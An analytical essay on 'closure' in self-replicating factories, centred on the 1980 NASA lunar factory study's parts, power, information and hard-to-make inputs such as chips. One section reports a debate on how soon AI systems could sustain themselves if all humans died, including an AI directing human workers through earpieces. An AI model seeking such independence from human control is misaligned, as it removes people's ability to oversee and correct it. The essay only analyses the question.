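1. If someone took apart every machine in existence, the result would be a finite number of parts. Many would be identical, and a large number would belong to common categories such as shafts, motors and wiring. Machines differ only in which of these parts they use, how the parts fit together and how big they are.
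2. A finite number of parts requires a finite number of machine operations. There are fewer operations than parts, because some machines can make more than one kind of part.
3. The number of machines is therefore finite too, and smaller than the number of operations.

They made a similar argument for materials. The number of materials is finite, and there are fewer processes than materials because one process can yield several, such as silicon and oxygen. The processed materials then need only a few standard forms, such as bars, rods, ingots and plates.

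The conclusion that the numbers are finite is sound, but the claims about which number is smaller do not follow from the reasons given. A machine may make several kinds of part, but a part may also need several operations. A steel gear, for example, might need casting, turning, tooth-cutting, hardening and grinding. There are probably still fewer operations than parts, because different parts share them. The NASA team thought that perhaps only 300 fundamentally distinct fabrication techniques were in widespread use, which must be far fewer than the kinds of part in the world's machines.

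Treating size as a minor difference between parts also means overlooking some of the machines needed to make them. According to Bradley, the length of a lathe's bed and the clearance above it limit the size of the parts it can make. A lathe that turns axles for a small robot cannot turn a ship's propeller shaft, although both are shafts.

A bigger problem is that the argument starts from every machine in existence, so the finite set it establishes could be all of world industry. A closed set weighing a billion tons would satisfy the argument as well as one weighing 100 tons. The team recognised that the minimum size was unknown, and this argument does not narrow it down.

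Existing industry shows that closure is possible at some size. Freitas and Merkle quote a writer named Friedman, who calls the factories of the United States "an existence proof" because together they can clearly produce more factories, "or where else did they come from?" The world economy is a safer example, since American factories also buy machines from abroad.

Critics objected that such an economy includes people, and that it would soon stop if they did not reproduce. Freitas and Merkle reply that medicine might one day end ageing, in which case people who never had children could run the economy indefinitely. They also reply that a system that makes all of its own structure counts as self-replicating whether or not people control it. The second reply is fair as a matter of definition, because parts closure concerns only what the machines can make. But neither reply removes the workers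 who load the lathes, fit the bearings and find the faults. If robots are to do this work instead, their parts have to be added to the list of parts the economy must make. An economy that closes with human workers doesn't show how much longer that list would be without them.

### The design cycle

To get a closed factory much smaller than the world economy, engineers would have to design one. Freitas and Gilbreath set out a procedure in which the engineer starts with a rough design and asks eleven questions about it. Can the system assemble all of its machines and their subassemblies? Can it make all the parts, extract all the materials and mine all the minerals? Can it transport, inspect and store everything? Can it repair, control and power all of its subsystems?

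The engineer asks each question three times, once each for qualitative, quantitative and throughput closure, for a total of 33 questions. If the system cannot make something, or cannot make enough of it, the engineer adds machines. If it is too slow, the engineer allows more time for replication or changes the machine's design.

Suppose that the joints of the assembly robots need gears and the factory has no way to cut them. The engineer adds a gear-cutting machine. It can cut the gears it contains, but it also needs a hardened cutter. That requires a furnace for hardening and a grinder for sharpening, and the grinder needs abrasive wheels. Once the factory can make all of these, the engineer checks whether it can make enough parts in time. If a copy of the factory needs 40,000 gears and the machine takes 20 minutes to cut one, cutting them all takes about 13,300 hours, or a year and a half.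 If the design allows only a year, the factory fails on throughput. A second gear cutter would solve this without adding any new kinds of part, but the factory would have to make more parts, including more gears.

After reaching closure, the engineer repeats the whole cycle to remove "overclosure", meaning capacity the factory doesn't need. The team thought the procedure was workable in theory but cumbersome, and asked for a more elegant one. More than twenty years later, Freitas and Merkle called it a "crude qualitative methodology". They found that the few later closure analyses mostly focused on whether a system could get every material it needed, and covered quantities and anything other than materials less thoroughly.

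The cycle cannot guarantee that a design will close. If r is one or above, each new machine creates at least as many gaps as it fills, and the engineer never finishes. The cycle also has to start from a parts list, which the team lacked.

### A million parts in a year

*LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the 1980 report, explains what a proper test would involve. (LMF stands for Lunar Manufacturing Facility, the team's name for its factory.) Someone would have to list every type and size of part in the seed, down to the nuts and washers, and how many of each it needs. They would then have to show that the fabrication machines could make all of them, in those quantities, within one year, from the metals and other materials the chemical plant supplied.

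The team did not attempt this because it estimated that the work would probably take "tens of thousands of man-hours" even for the simplest systems, and the seed was more complex than that. The team had less than 1,280 hours, the equivalent of four people working full-time for eight weeks, to design the whole factory. It instead offered a plausibility argument based on a general list of parts found in many machines on Earth, such as bolts, pulleys, shafts, springs, gaskets, pipes and hoses. If the factory could make every class of part on that list, it could probably make its own machines.

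Of the 300 or so techniques in use, the team chose four that it thought were probably enough for replication:

- **Plaster casting** makes most of the parts. A casting robot presses a pattern into wet plaster, or carves the shape directly, and molten aluminium then fills the mould.
- **Laser machining** cuts, welds and smooths the parts that need a better finish, perhaps a tenth of the total.
- **Vapour deposition** builds up thin sheets of aluminium for mirrors and solar cells. The laser can also slice the sheets into wire.
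- **Extrusion** draws molten basalt into thread, which insulates the wire.

The system is more complex than the number four suggests. Plaster melts at about the same temperature as basalt, so basalt parts need iron moulds. To cast the iron moulds, the robot needs moulds of heat-resistant cement and a kiln to set them. The preferred cement contains alumina, and the team's simplest method for shaping alumina needs a very fine powder. So the factory also needs a ball mill, a drum in which steel balls grind the material, and a magnet to remove the iron that rubs off the balls. Plaster itself needs water, which boils away in a vacuum, so the casting robot has to work in a pressurised chamber. All this equipment has parts of its own, including good seals for the chamber.

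To check whether the casting robot could keep up, the team had to guess the mass of a typical part. An aircraft of the time had about 100,000 parts averaging a kilogram each, and car parts averaged perhaps half a kilogram. The team assumed an average of only 0.1 kilograms, which gives the 100-ton seed about a million parts. A solid piece of aluminium of that mass is a little over three centimetres across, so about 100 would fit in each batch if the casting bay measures one square metre and the robot can use a tenth of it. Making a million parts in a year would then take 10,000 batches, which allows about 52 minutes per batch, or roughly 30 seconds to mould each part.

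The team thought this speed was feasible, since most parts would be simple or would have a pattern ready. Assuming light parts is also cautious, because heavier parts would mean fewer to make. But the schedule uses every hour of the year and leaves no time for breakdowns or rejected parts. The casting robot also has to prepare the plaster surfaces for the aluminium sheets, and the solar cells need about 10,000 square metres of sheet. If each surface fills the one-metre bay and is used only once, that adds 10,000 batches and cuts the time per batch to 26 minutes. A second casting robot would make up for this, and the factory's two identical halves leave room for one.

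The number of different parts is much less well supported. The team put it at perhaps a thousand by assuming that the seed contains an average of 1,000 copies of each. The casting robot keeps a pattern for each kind of part, so on this assumption the patterns would weigh only 100 kilograms in total. With an average of 100 copies, there would be 10,000 kinds of part and a ton of patterns. With ten copies, there would be 100,000 kinds and ten tons, a tenth of the seed's mass. Bolts and other fasteners would raise the average, but the seed has only five paving robots, so a part used once in each of them and nowhere else has just five copies.

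The appendix describes a computer-run system at Ingersoll-Rand in which six machine tools could make about 500 different parts. That is half the assumed thousand, which suggests that the variety of parts alone was not far beyond 1970s technology. However, three operators and a supervisor ran each shift, and the system mainly made parts for hoists and winches and did not have to make parts for its own machine tools.

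The whole plausibility argument has the same gap. The calculation makes it believable that one robot could make a million small, simple castings in a year. It doesn't show that the four processes can make the parts of the casting robot, the furnaces, the ball mill and the vapour-deposition equipment. Some classes on the general list are also doubtful. Gaskets, seals and hoses on Earth are usually rubber or plastic, whereas the four processes work mainly with metal, basalt and ceramics. Electronics are missing because the appendix treats them as a separate kind of manufacturing.

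The team asked directly whether the factory could make its own laser. The gases would be no great problem, since the factory could extract far more carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium than it needed. The mirrors at the laser's ends must be highly accurate, but one laser could finish the mirrors for the next by sweeping its beam over a roughly shaped blank. The team wrote that the question of whether the factory could make and assemble the rest of the laser "cannot be answered satisfactorily at the present time", though it saw no difficulty that looked unresolvable.

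Another option is to design the factory without a laser. Freitas and Merkle describe a later lunar factory design by the roboticist Gregory Chirikjian that relies on casting. They quote him as saying that castings can make new moulds and the moulds can make new castings, while a process that uses a laser requires the factory to reproduce a laser. Casting closes that one loop, but the factory still needs a machine to finish the parts that don't come out of the mould ready to use, and it has to reproduce that machine instead of the laser.

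## Energy closure and information closure

A factory that can make all its own parts still needs power to drive its machines and instructions for them to follow. The team that designed the 1980 lunar factory estimated how much of each it would need. The power estimates are fairly sound as rough engineering. The information estimates are consistent too, but they measure only the size of the instructions, and a factory that runs without people needs more than enough memory to store them.

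### The lunar factory's power budget

Freitas and Gilbreath estimate how much power each subsystem of the 100-ton seed would use. The table below combines some of their entries.

| Subsystem | Estimated power (kW) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 380–11,000 |
| Fabrication | 0.3–345 |
| Assembly, warehouse, transport and repair | 56–76 |
| Central computer | 37 |
| Mining and paving robots | up to 20 |
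| Total | 470–11,500 |

The column adds up, although the low total includes no power for the mining and paving robots. The original table has no power figure for making electronics, but an appendix gives one of about 20 kilowatts, which is too little to change the result.

Chemical processing accounts for 80 percent of the low total and 96 percent of the high one. The team estimated the power it would need by multiplying the mass of the factory's chemical sector by the power per kilogram of equipment in earlier designs. Those designs ranged from 25 watts per kilogram for an aluminium plant to 140 for a plant that uses carbon and silicon to strip the oxygen from minerals at high temperature. The team thought the lower values more appropriate because the lunar factory would rely mainly on acid in solution, which takes much less energy.

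One of the earlier designs was an acid plant that used 37 watts per kilogram. If the whole chemical sector used power at that rate, it would need between 0.57 and 2.8 megawatts, bringing the factory's total to between about 0.7 and 3.3 megawatts.

A canopy of solar cells over the factory floor would supply the power. *LMF Solar Canopy Power Supply*, another appendix to the 1980 report, uses a figure of 150 watts per square metre. A circle with a radius of 60 metres covers about 11,300 square metres, so the canopy would deliver 1.7 megawatts. This matches the factory's nominal demand in the report because the appendix sizes the canopy to meet that demand. The report doesn't show how the demand figure follows from the subsystem estimates. At the low end of the range for an acid plant, 1.7 megawatts is ample, but at the high end it is about half of what the factory would need.

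A larger canopy would make up the difference, but at 3.3 megawatts it would weigh about 43 tons instead of 22. At 11.5 megawatts it would weigh about 150 tons, more than the rest of the seed combined.

The figure of 150 watts also assumes "high quality" cells with sunlight striking them at 45 degrees, which implies an efficiency of about 16 percent. Cells made by the factory might be worse. At 5 percent, the same canopy would supply only 0.54 megawatts, barely above the lowest estimate of demand. Some of the work does not need the cells, however. The paving robots melt soil with focused sunlight, and the fabrication sector has three 30-kilowatt solar furnaces for melting metal and basalt. Both use mirrors, which are much easier to make than solar cells.

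The canopy has no storage, so the factory stands idle through each lunar night and needs two calendar years to do a year's work. The appendix lists several ways to keep going, including batteries, flywheels, compressed gas and power beamed from orbit, but the team did not explore them in depth. Running at 1.7 megawatts through a two-week night takes about 600 megawatt-hours. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, typical of a good modern battery, storing that much energy would take 3,000 tons of batteries for a 100-ton factory. For its other design, the team suggests using spare daytime power to make fuel, such as aluminium or magnesium to burn with oxygen. Stopping at night slows replication but does not break energy closure, since the factory still supplies all the power it uses.

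### Making the power plant

Energy closure requires a factory to make its power plant as well as run it. Von Tiesenhausen's design, in which complete factories build other complete factories, might need gigawatts. The team rejected a single nuclear plant as too massive and too hard to replicate, which left solar power. Besides its regular products, each factory would make enough solar equipment to power its copies. In the 100-ton seed, the solar canopy accounts for 22 tons, so more than a fifth of what the factory builds each year is power equipment.

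Whether the factory can sustain this depends on how much energy it takes to make the cells. A supply of 1.7 megawatts provides about 15 gigawatt-hours in a working year, or 150 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of output. This is about ten times what a modern smelter uses to make a kilogram of aluminium from refined oxide, but the lunar factory also has to process at least 40 kilograms of soil for each kilogram it makes.

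The appendix on the canopy gives its mass but not the energy needed to make it. If building the canopy takes an average amount of energy per kilogram, it generates that much energy in less than a quarter of a working year. If building it takes ten times the average, it requires more than two years' power, so the factory cannot copy itself in one year.

In the 1980 design, power grows in step with everything else. Freitas and Zachary put the capacity after thousandfold growth at 2 gigawatts, the seed's 1.7 megawatts multiplied by a thousand and rounded up. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) instead reports a power surplus that grows exponentially, in a model of a lunar industry that develops over six generations of machines. The industry makes solar cells on the Moon from the start. Most equipment retires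 at the end of its generation, but the cells stay in use and accumulate. The modellers deliberately included more cell-making machines than the industry needed. If each set of machines makes more cells than its successors use, the surplus grows along with the industry.

This result depends on the machine that makes the cells. In the model, the machine weighs less than 200 kilograms, uses half a kilowatt and works from the first generation onwards. Metzger and colleagues took its mass, power and output from two earlier studies of making solar cells on the Moon. The surplus follows from those figures, so it cannot confirm them. Metzger and colleagues also leave out cells lost to radiation and micrometeoroids, reasoning that the surplus could cover the losses.

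The assumption therefore makes energy closure a question of materials and parts. An industry that can purify silicon and build more cell-making machines will have plenty of power, at least while the sun shines. Even with the surplus, cutting the time in sunlight from 70 percent, which is possible on some polar peaks, to 40 percent reduced the modeled industry's growth more than tenfold.

As Freitas and Merkle note, existing industry on Earth shows that closure is possible for energy as well as materials. Because people direct the factories, it does not show the same for information.

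### Description, commands and judgement

A self-replicating factory needs three kinds of information: a description of its machines to copy them, commands to run them from moment to moment, and judgement, the ability to work out what has gone wrong, decide what to do about it and improve the designs. The 1980 study puts the description at 272 billion bits and the commands at about 16 billion, but gives no separate figure for judgement.

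The plant that breaks down minerals with acid shows how the team reached these numbers. It consists of 34 units, such as tanks, centrifuges and distillation towers, and 111 junctions with at least one valve each. The team allowed two million bits to describe each unit, about as much as a 200-page book, and half as much for each valve, for a total of roughly 180 million bits. It allowed 10,000 words of computer memory per unit and 1,000 per valve for the commands, a total of only about 7 million bits.

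The team thought 7 million bits would be enough for normal operation and troubleshooting. That figure doesn't cover the difficult part of running the plant, which is finding and fixing the cause when a pipe bursts, a fixture jams or something explodes. Mobile repair robots would have to do that work.

The totals for the whole factory add up, but they are very rough. The description includes 100 billion bits for a map of the landing site, which does not describe the factory. Another 100 billion bits describe a million parts, at 100,000 bits each. Yet the team also assumed only about a thousand different kinds of part, and describing each kind once would take 100 million bits. On the other hand, the team mapped the surface of each part in millimetre-wide squares, which is far too coarse for a ball bearing, and the table has no entry for the design of the electronics.

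These errors matter little in practice. Even 272 billion bits is only 34 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. The team already thought foreseeable computers could meet the requirement, so storage was never likely to prevent information closure.

The design assigns most of the work that needs judgement to mobile repair robots, which would assemble machines from subassemblies, test and debug them, diagnose faults, and take machines apart to repair them. The seed has four of these one-ton robots. The team started from a British starship design in which one robot could look after 100 tons of equipment for a century, and allowed four to be cautious. The starship did not have to reproduce, but the lunar factory's four robots would also have to do the final assembly of 100 tons of new machinery a year, or 25 tons each.

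According to Freitas and Gilbreath, nobody had yet tried to build a robot for final assembly, and the problem needed more research before anyone could practically design or deploy the factory. General Motors had considered automating the assembly of whole vehicles but limited its studies to subassemblies.

Faults would also be common. A computer-run machining system at Lockheed, one of the most advanced of its day, made parts correctly in five out of six tries. At that rate, a factory that needed a million good parts would also make 200,000 bad ones, which it would have to catch before they went into a machine.

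A Japanese government programme for unmanned factories, which the NASA team followed closely, treated commands and judgement as separate problems. Its planners expected computers to control production by 1980–85, but expected people to control maintenance until computers took over in 2000–2005.

Richard Laing, a member of the NASA team, had shown that a machine could in principle inspect itself piece by piece and describe its current structure. To help diagnose faults, it could compare this description with the stored one and detect what had changed. It would still have to decide which changes mattered, since a worn bearing and a useful modification both differ from the original plan. The team expected improvements to the design itself to come largely from people, who could upgrade later factories "by remote design and control".

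### Who directs the factory

The team concentrated on a fully autonomous factory because that was the greatest technical challenge. The team also allowed for remote operation from Earth, a human crew, or a combination in which the factory's computer would handle routine work while people supervised.

Only full autonomy gives information closure. A supervised factory can run by itself until a problem arises that its computer cannot solve. A remotely operated factory can still make a complete material copy of itself, but neither the original nor the copy will work if the radio link fails.

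A human crew would not by itself give the factory information closure. The instructions would come from inside the factory, but the factory did not make the crew, and each copy would need another trained crew. If we count the crew as part of the system, as in the argument that the world economy is closed, the system would have to supply food and air, and also raise and teach the next crew.

The Tukey ratio does not count information sent from Earth. It compares masses, and a radio signal has none, so a factory run entirely from Earth could have a ratio of zero. Remote operation does require human labour, however. Metzger and colleagues propose starting with it. Because signals take about 2.5 seconds to reach the Moon and return, an operator would work in a simulation of the robot and its surroundings, and the real robot would imitate the simulated one. But the number of operators would have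 to grow with the industry, and the method would not work at the distance of the asteroid belt. Their plan therefore makes each generation of machines more autonomous than the last.

"Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization" measures autonomy on a scale by the roboticist Hans Moravec that runs from insect to human. It projects that by the time the lunar industry can support itself, it will need only "mouse-level" robots, which learn from simple positive and negative feedback. Robots would have to reach the human level to deal with the unexpected by abstract reasoning.

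That seems very little for an industry that is supposed to make its own computer chips. The plan is plausible only because people on Earth would supply most of the knowledge. Metzger and colleagues note that existing technology would not have to be reinvented on the Moon. But this knowledge is still an outside input, even if it arrives only once, and the plan depends on people being able to pass on all of the knowledge the machines need.

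### What computer viruses prove

Freitas and Merkle argue that artificial systems have already achieved complete information closure. They cite tens of thousands of kinds of computer virus, along with other self-copying programs, as an "existence proof". They add that describing a self-replicating system can take surprisingly little information, often less than a million bits.

Computer viruses show that instructions can spread without a person directing each copy. But information closure, by Freitas and Merkle's own definition, covers every process of self-construction, and a virus constructs only more code. The infected computer supplies the processor, the memory and the software that copies files, while people build the computer and keep it running. No virus controls the mines, furnaces and chip plants it would need to make its own computer.

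The 1980 report, which Freitas co-edited, contains a good reply to this argument. It compares the fuse-inserting robot to a virus that injects its DNA into a bacterium and leaves the bacterium's machinery to make new viruses. The robot and the virus can each use a short program because their surroundings are already highly organised, and the same is true of computer viruses. We can therefore infer little from a short program about how much information a factory would need to start from soil.

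Copying a file is also unusually easy to control, because every copy should be identical to the original and a computer can check this bit by bit. In a factory, ore varies, tools wear down and two castings from the same mould can differ, so the controller has to decide whether each difference matters and what to change. Von Neumann had already shown with his tape that instructions can be copied in principle, and viruses confirm it in practice, but neither tests whether a machine can manage physical production.

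### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A description and a set of commands can contain only what somebody has recorded. Skilled workers also rely on tacit knowledge, which they have never written down and may be unable to put into words. If production depends on this knowledge, an AI system could have every manual and drawing and still be unable to run the plant.

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate this problem for chip making in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Lee writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. They discuss when AI systems could sustain themselves and keep growing if every human died, which Cotra expects far sooner than Lee does.

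Lee asks how long the rest of humanity would take to restart the semiconductor plants if everyone employed in the industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. Lee thinks it could quite possibly take decades. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know very specific things, such as the settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem. Lee suspects that much of the rest of the economy works similarly.

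The thought experiment illustrates how a plant could have complete documents and still lack information closure. The estimate of decades is only a guess, though, and may be too pessimistic, since retired engineers and university researchers would still be around to help.

Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on the Taiwanese worker's job, because automating it would be profitable. They would use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Cotra also argues that AI systems may become good enough at learning in general to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve quickly by experiment.

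The case for training AI on the work depends on whether companies have enough reason to do it. Lee doubts that replacing the workers would make a plant much faster, and suggests the main saving might be their salaries. Cotra answers that the larger gain would come from building more plants. AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and a shortage of trained people makes it harder to expand production elsewhere. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable, but thinks the difficulty of transferring tacit knowledge may be what keeps companies from building them. If so, companies have a strong reason to train AI on that knowledge.

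Lee also expects that plants have already automated most of their routine tasks, and that people remain partly because machines sometimes need fixing. The NASA team made the same division between the commands for the acid plant and the repair robots. Training an AI system for repairs is harder, because it would have to learn from faults that may be rare and different each time.

The incentive to automate is weaker further up the supply chain. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that chip making relies on many thousands of components from other industries, where automating one narrow job may not be worth the expense. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these jobs. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together by training on a broad range of material, and Cotra thinks robots could learn physical skills in a similar way.

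Learning by trial would not require anyone to have recorded the workers' skills in advance, which makes it the better answer to Lee's scenario, but experiments in a chip plant are slow. A wafer can spend two or three months passing through an advanced plant, and some defects show up only in the finished chip. If each correction had to wait for a finished wafer, ten corrections in a row would take around two years. An AI system could shorten this by testing many settings at once and measuring wafers along the way, but it could not avoid the wait altogether, however fast it reasoned.

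Cotra describes an AI system directing unskilled workers who wear head-mounted cameras and hear its instructions through earpieces. This reverses the roles in NASA's remote-controlled factory, where people would supply the instructions and machines would do the physical work. The AI system would have information closure if it could direct every task, even though it would still depend on people for physical work. Lee agrees that such an arrangement could become possible well before robots can replace people, but doubts that the workers would put up with it.

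To find out how far real plants are from this, Cotra proposes studying what people and robots each do at TSMC and in the rest of the AI supply chain. Counting automated tasks would be a start, but it could make a plant look more independent than it is. If machines did 99 percent of the tasks and people handled only the breakdowns, the plant would still stop at the first breakdown without those people.

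## The inputs hardest to close

Some physical inputs are much harder to make than the rest. The space-manufacturing studies put them at 4 to 10 percent of the total, which means 90 to 96 percent closure. The studies behind that figure addressed an easier problem than designing a closed factory, so it doesn't show that engineers had nearly designed one.

### Where 90 to 96 percent comes from

*Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the chapter on replication in the NASA proceedings, takes the range from three earlier works and limits it to "specific nonreplicating production applications", meaning factories that did not have to copy themselves. Freitas and Zachary (1981) and later Freitas and Merkle repeat the range with the same qualification.

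The first of the three works is General Dynamics Convair's *Lunar Resources Utilization for Space Construction* (1979), a study that Ed Bock managed. It compares ways of building solar power satellites, which would collect sunlight in orbit and beam the energy to Earth as microwaves. The programme would build one 10-gigawatt satellite a year for 30 years, either entirely from Earth materials or mostly from lunar ones. The NASA chapter cites the study in connection with "bootstrapping", in which an industry uses its own output to expand. But Bock's team left bootstrapping out because a rising production rate would have been hard to compare with the steady rate of the Earth-based programme.

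The engineers looked for lunar materials that could do the same job as those in the satellite's components, first as direct replacements and then with some redesign. According to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS Built of Lunar Materials* (1984), these changes raised the lunar share to about 90 percent of the satellite's mass. A National Space Society summary gives the same figure and adds that lunar materials would become cost-effective if the programme built more than 30 satellites.

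MIT Space Systems Laboratory's *Extraterrestrial Processing and Manufacturing of Large Space Systems* (1979) shows more clearly what made up the other few percent. The study designed a space factory to make about 100,000 tons of satellite components a year, again enough for one 10-gigawatt satellite. About 4,400 tons of that would come from Earth.

| Input from Earth | Mass in the factory's yearly output (tons) |
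|---|---|
| Klystron parts | 3,200 |
| Voltage converter parts | 630 |
| Kapton tape | 390 |
| Foaming agents for glass | 150 |
| Dopants | negligible |

Klystrons are vacuum tubes that would generate the microwaves. The MIT engineers judged some parts of the klystrons and converters too difficult to make in space, and these parts account for 88 percent of the imports. The rest are materials they did not expect to get from the Moon, including Kapton, a heat-resistant plastic, and dopants, trace elements that adjust silicon's electrical properties. The dopants weigh so little that the study lists no figure for them, but 13,000 tons of silicon would make very poor solar cells without them.

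The same design has 90, 96 or 97 percent closure, depending on what one counts. If 4.4 percent of the factory's output comes from Earth, 95.6 percent is lunar, which may be the source of the 96 percent in the NASA range. More than 3,000 tons of other Earth-made components would join the satellite during final assembly. That raises the imported share to 7 or 8 percent, and the study rounds the lunar share of the finished satellite to 90 percent. Imports are only about 3 percent of everything that enters the factory, a third of which becomes waste.

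All three percentages are shares of mass, and they leave out the factory itself. Its ten products are all satellite components, such as solar cells, beams and cables, and none is a furnace, robot or machine tool. The lunar materials arrive already refined, and the crew and their supplies come from Earth. A solar power satellite is also unusually easy to make from lunar material, since more than 90 percent of the factory's output is aluminium, silicon, silica and natural lunar glass. A self-replicating factory would have to make pumps, motors, gears and cutting tools as well.

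The third work the NASA chapter cites is by the physicist Gerard O'Neill and colleagues (1980). O'Neill had been a technical reviewer for Bock's study, which also drew on the MIT work, and both 1979 studies started from a NASA baseline design for the satellite. Because the three findings are not independent, their agreement is weak evidence about how much of a factory could come from the Moon.

The NASA team's own calculation from lunar soil also suggested importing 5 to 10 percent, but it does not confirm the earlier figure because it counted only chemical elements. A silicon chip is almost entirely lunar by that measure. The satellite studies also counted components that were too hard to make.

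### Ball bearings and precision instruments

The NASA chapter gives three examples of vitamins: microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. It describes them as light but hard to manufacture, and suggests that making them automatically away from Earth might not be worth the cost "except in the longer term". It does not claim that a factory could never make them.

A ball bearing lets a shaft turn with little friction. Its balls have to be very hard, and in an ordinary precision bearing they must be round to within about a thousandth of a millimetre. The plaster casting that *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* proposes for most of the lunar factory's parts is accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre on small pieces. That is about a hundred times too coarse, so the factory would have to grind and polish each ball after casting it, as well as harden it.

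Ellery met a similar problem when trying to build a motor from 3D-printed parts. The first version turned a rotor with wires that contract when heated. The printed layers were so coarse that the plastic parts rubbed against each other too much, so the team had to remake the motor in aluminium and steel to show that the principle worked. The motor was an early prototype, but it shows that a part can have the right shape and still be useless because its surface is too rough.

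To check a bearing ball to a thousandth of a millimetre, the factory needs an instrument that can detect even smaller errors, and it would have to make that instrument with less accurate machines. Toolmakers solved this problem long ago. If they rub three metal plates against one another in turn, the high spots wear away until all three are flat, even if none was flat to begin with. Bearing makers use a similar method, rolling balls between grinding plates in constantly changing directions so that the errors average out.

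Precision therefore adds processes and time, but it does not have to add much heavy machinery. Designers can also replace some ball bearings with bushings, which are plain sleeves that a shaft turns inside. Chips have no such easy substitute, and the machinery for making them is very heavy compared with the chips themselves.

### Why chips head the list

Friedman, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, points out that 96 percent closure would cut the mass shipped to the Moon by a factor of 25, but thinks the producer-to-product mass ratio deserves more emphasis. This ratio is the mass of the equipment needed to make an item divided by the mass of the item. If it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of chips, an early self-replicating factory does better to import the chips than to copy the equipment. Friedman gives this as the reason microelectronics are at "the top of everyone's list"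 of vitamins, the parts a factory imports.

Freitas and Merkle put the ratio for chips at about 35,000 by dividing several tons by several ounces. A metric ton contains about 35,000 ounces, so the figure is a unit conversion rather than a measurement of any chip-making machine, though it still illustrates Friedman's point.

They also estimate that if the machine made one chip a minute, it would make its own mass in chips in about 24 days. That works only if every chip weighs at least an ounce, but a bare chip one centimetre square weighs about 0.2 grams. At that weight, a one-ton machine making one chip a minute would produce about 105 kilograms of chips a year and take more than nine years to match its own mass. By comparison, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* describes a design for a lunar fibreglass plant that would weigh 111 tons and produce 9,100 tons a year, or 82 times its own mass.

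A factory needs far fewer chips than structural parts. If each new 100-ton factory needs 10 kilograms of chips, the one-ton machine could make them in five weeks and would be idle for the rest of the year. But the new factory still needs its own chip-making machine, and engineers cannot shrink the machine to suit such a small demand. The NASA team assumed that they could shrink the fibreglass plant if the factory needed less fibre. Friedman's objection therefore applies mainly to the early stages, because a large industry could keep the chip-making machine busy all year and spread its mass over many factories.

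Freitas and Merkle reply that the objection holds for large machines but not for molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build things by placing atoms precisely. Their example is a robot arm designed by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. It would consist of about 4 million atoms in about 50 parts, so the ratio of its mass to that of its average part would be about 50. At a million atoms a second, it could process its own mass in about four seconds.

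Nobody has built this arm, so its speed is a design goal. The ratio of 50 also means less than it seems to, because it is just the number of parts in the arm. Any machine weighs as much as all its parts together, so a lathe that made its own 1,000 parts one at a time would have an average ratio of 1,000. The ratio for the arm also leaves out the equipment that would power and control the arm and prepare its supply of molecules. If that equipment weighed a thousand times as much as the arm, the ratio would be around 50,000, worse than the one for chips.

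### The 1980 allowance and a modern chip plant

The NASA team included chip-making equipment in one version of its 100-ton seed. The appendix *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* allows 7,000 kilograms and perhaps 20 kilowatts of power for it. Both numbers come from a personal communication, and the appendix does not break them down by machine. The study's main table allows only 3,000 kilograms for the same equipment. Another team at the 1980 study, whose work appears in the proceedings edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, expected an orbiting factory to make electronic components in the medium term, before it could make complete robots or satellites.

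The plants that make today's most advanced chips are far larger. They print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. One of these machines weighs roughly 150 tons, costs hundreds of millions of dollars and uses more than a megawatt. That makes it heavier than the whole lunar seed and more than 20 times as heavy as the 1980 allowance for all electronics equipment. It would also use more than half of the 1.7 megawatts from the seed's solar canopy.

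A large plant has many such machines, along with hundreds of others that deposit, etch, clean and measure layers of material. It can cost more than 20 billion dollars and use 100 megawatts, which is 5,000 times the power that the NASA team allowed. ASML alone buys from about 5,000 suppliers. The silicon must contain less than about one foreign atom per billion, whereas the metallurgical-grade silicon that the MIT study expected from the Moon is typically 1 or 2 percent impurities. The plant also needs very pure water, gases and chemicals, as well as people with the tacit knowledge to run it.

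This comparison is somewhat unfair to the NASA team, which was not trying to make chips like these. A leading processor in 1980 had tens of thousands of transistors, while a current AI chip has more than 100 billion. The controller for a lathe or a pump does not need a chip that advanced. Equipment for making simpler chips could be much lighter than a modern plant, though it would still have to purify and pattern silicon. Neither the 7-ton figure nor the weight of a modern plant shows how light a complete set of such equipment could be.

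Using simple chips also creates a problem, because the factory needs more of them. The NASA team wanted its computer to store 272 billion bits, and the largest memory chips sold in 1980 held about 65,000 bits each. The computer would have needed more than 4 million of them, so to copy itself in a year, the factory would have had to make eight a minute, day and night. It would need only a handful of modern memory chips, but making them would require a modern plant. The team correctly expected computers to improve, but most of the improvement came from chips that are much harder to manufacture.

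### Vacuum tubes instead of chips

Ellery considers a chip foundry "totally infeasible" as part of a self-replicating system. The 2016 paper puts the cost of one at around 10 billion, which is now out of date for the most advanced plants. It also counts about 30 complex physical and chemical processes, which together need a large stock of reagents. Without a foundry, the design cannot use present-day computers and software or high-efficiency solar cells. Ellery considered printed plastic electronics but rejected them because they are often unstable and their ingredients would be very hard to make from lunar material.

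The proposed electronics use simple parts. A resistor can be a length of wire, a capacitor is two metal plates with an insulator between them, and an inductor is a coil. Ellery would use vacuum tubes, in which a heated filament makes a metal surface give off electrons, to amplify and switch signals. Besides glass or ceramic for the envelope, a tube needs mainly nickel and tungsten, which the design already gets from meteorites.

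Tubes withstand radiation better than chips do, and they can last a long time if they stay switched on at a steady temperature. Ellery cites a BBC transmitter tube that ran for 232,592 hours between 1935 and 1961. But a computer needs many tubes. Colossus, the British code-breaking computer of the Second World War, had 2,400. Even if every tube lasted as long on average as the BBC's, a machine of that size would lose one about every four days.

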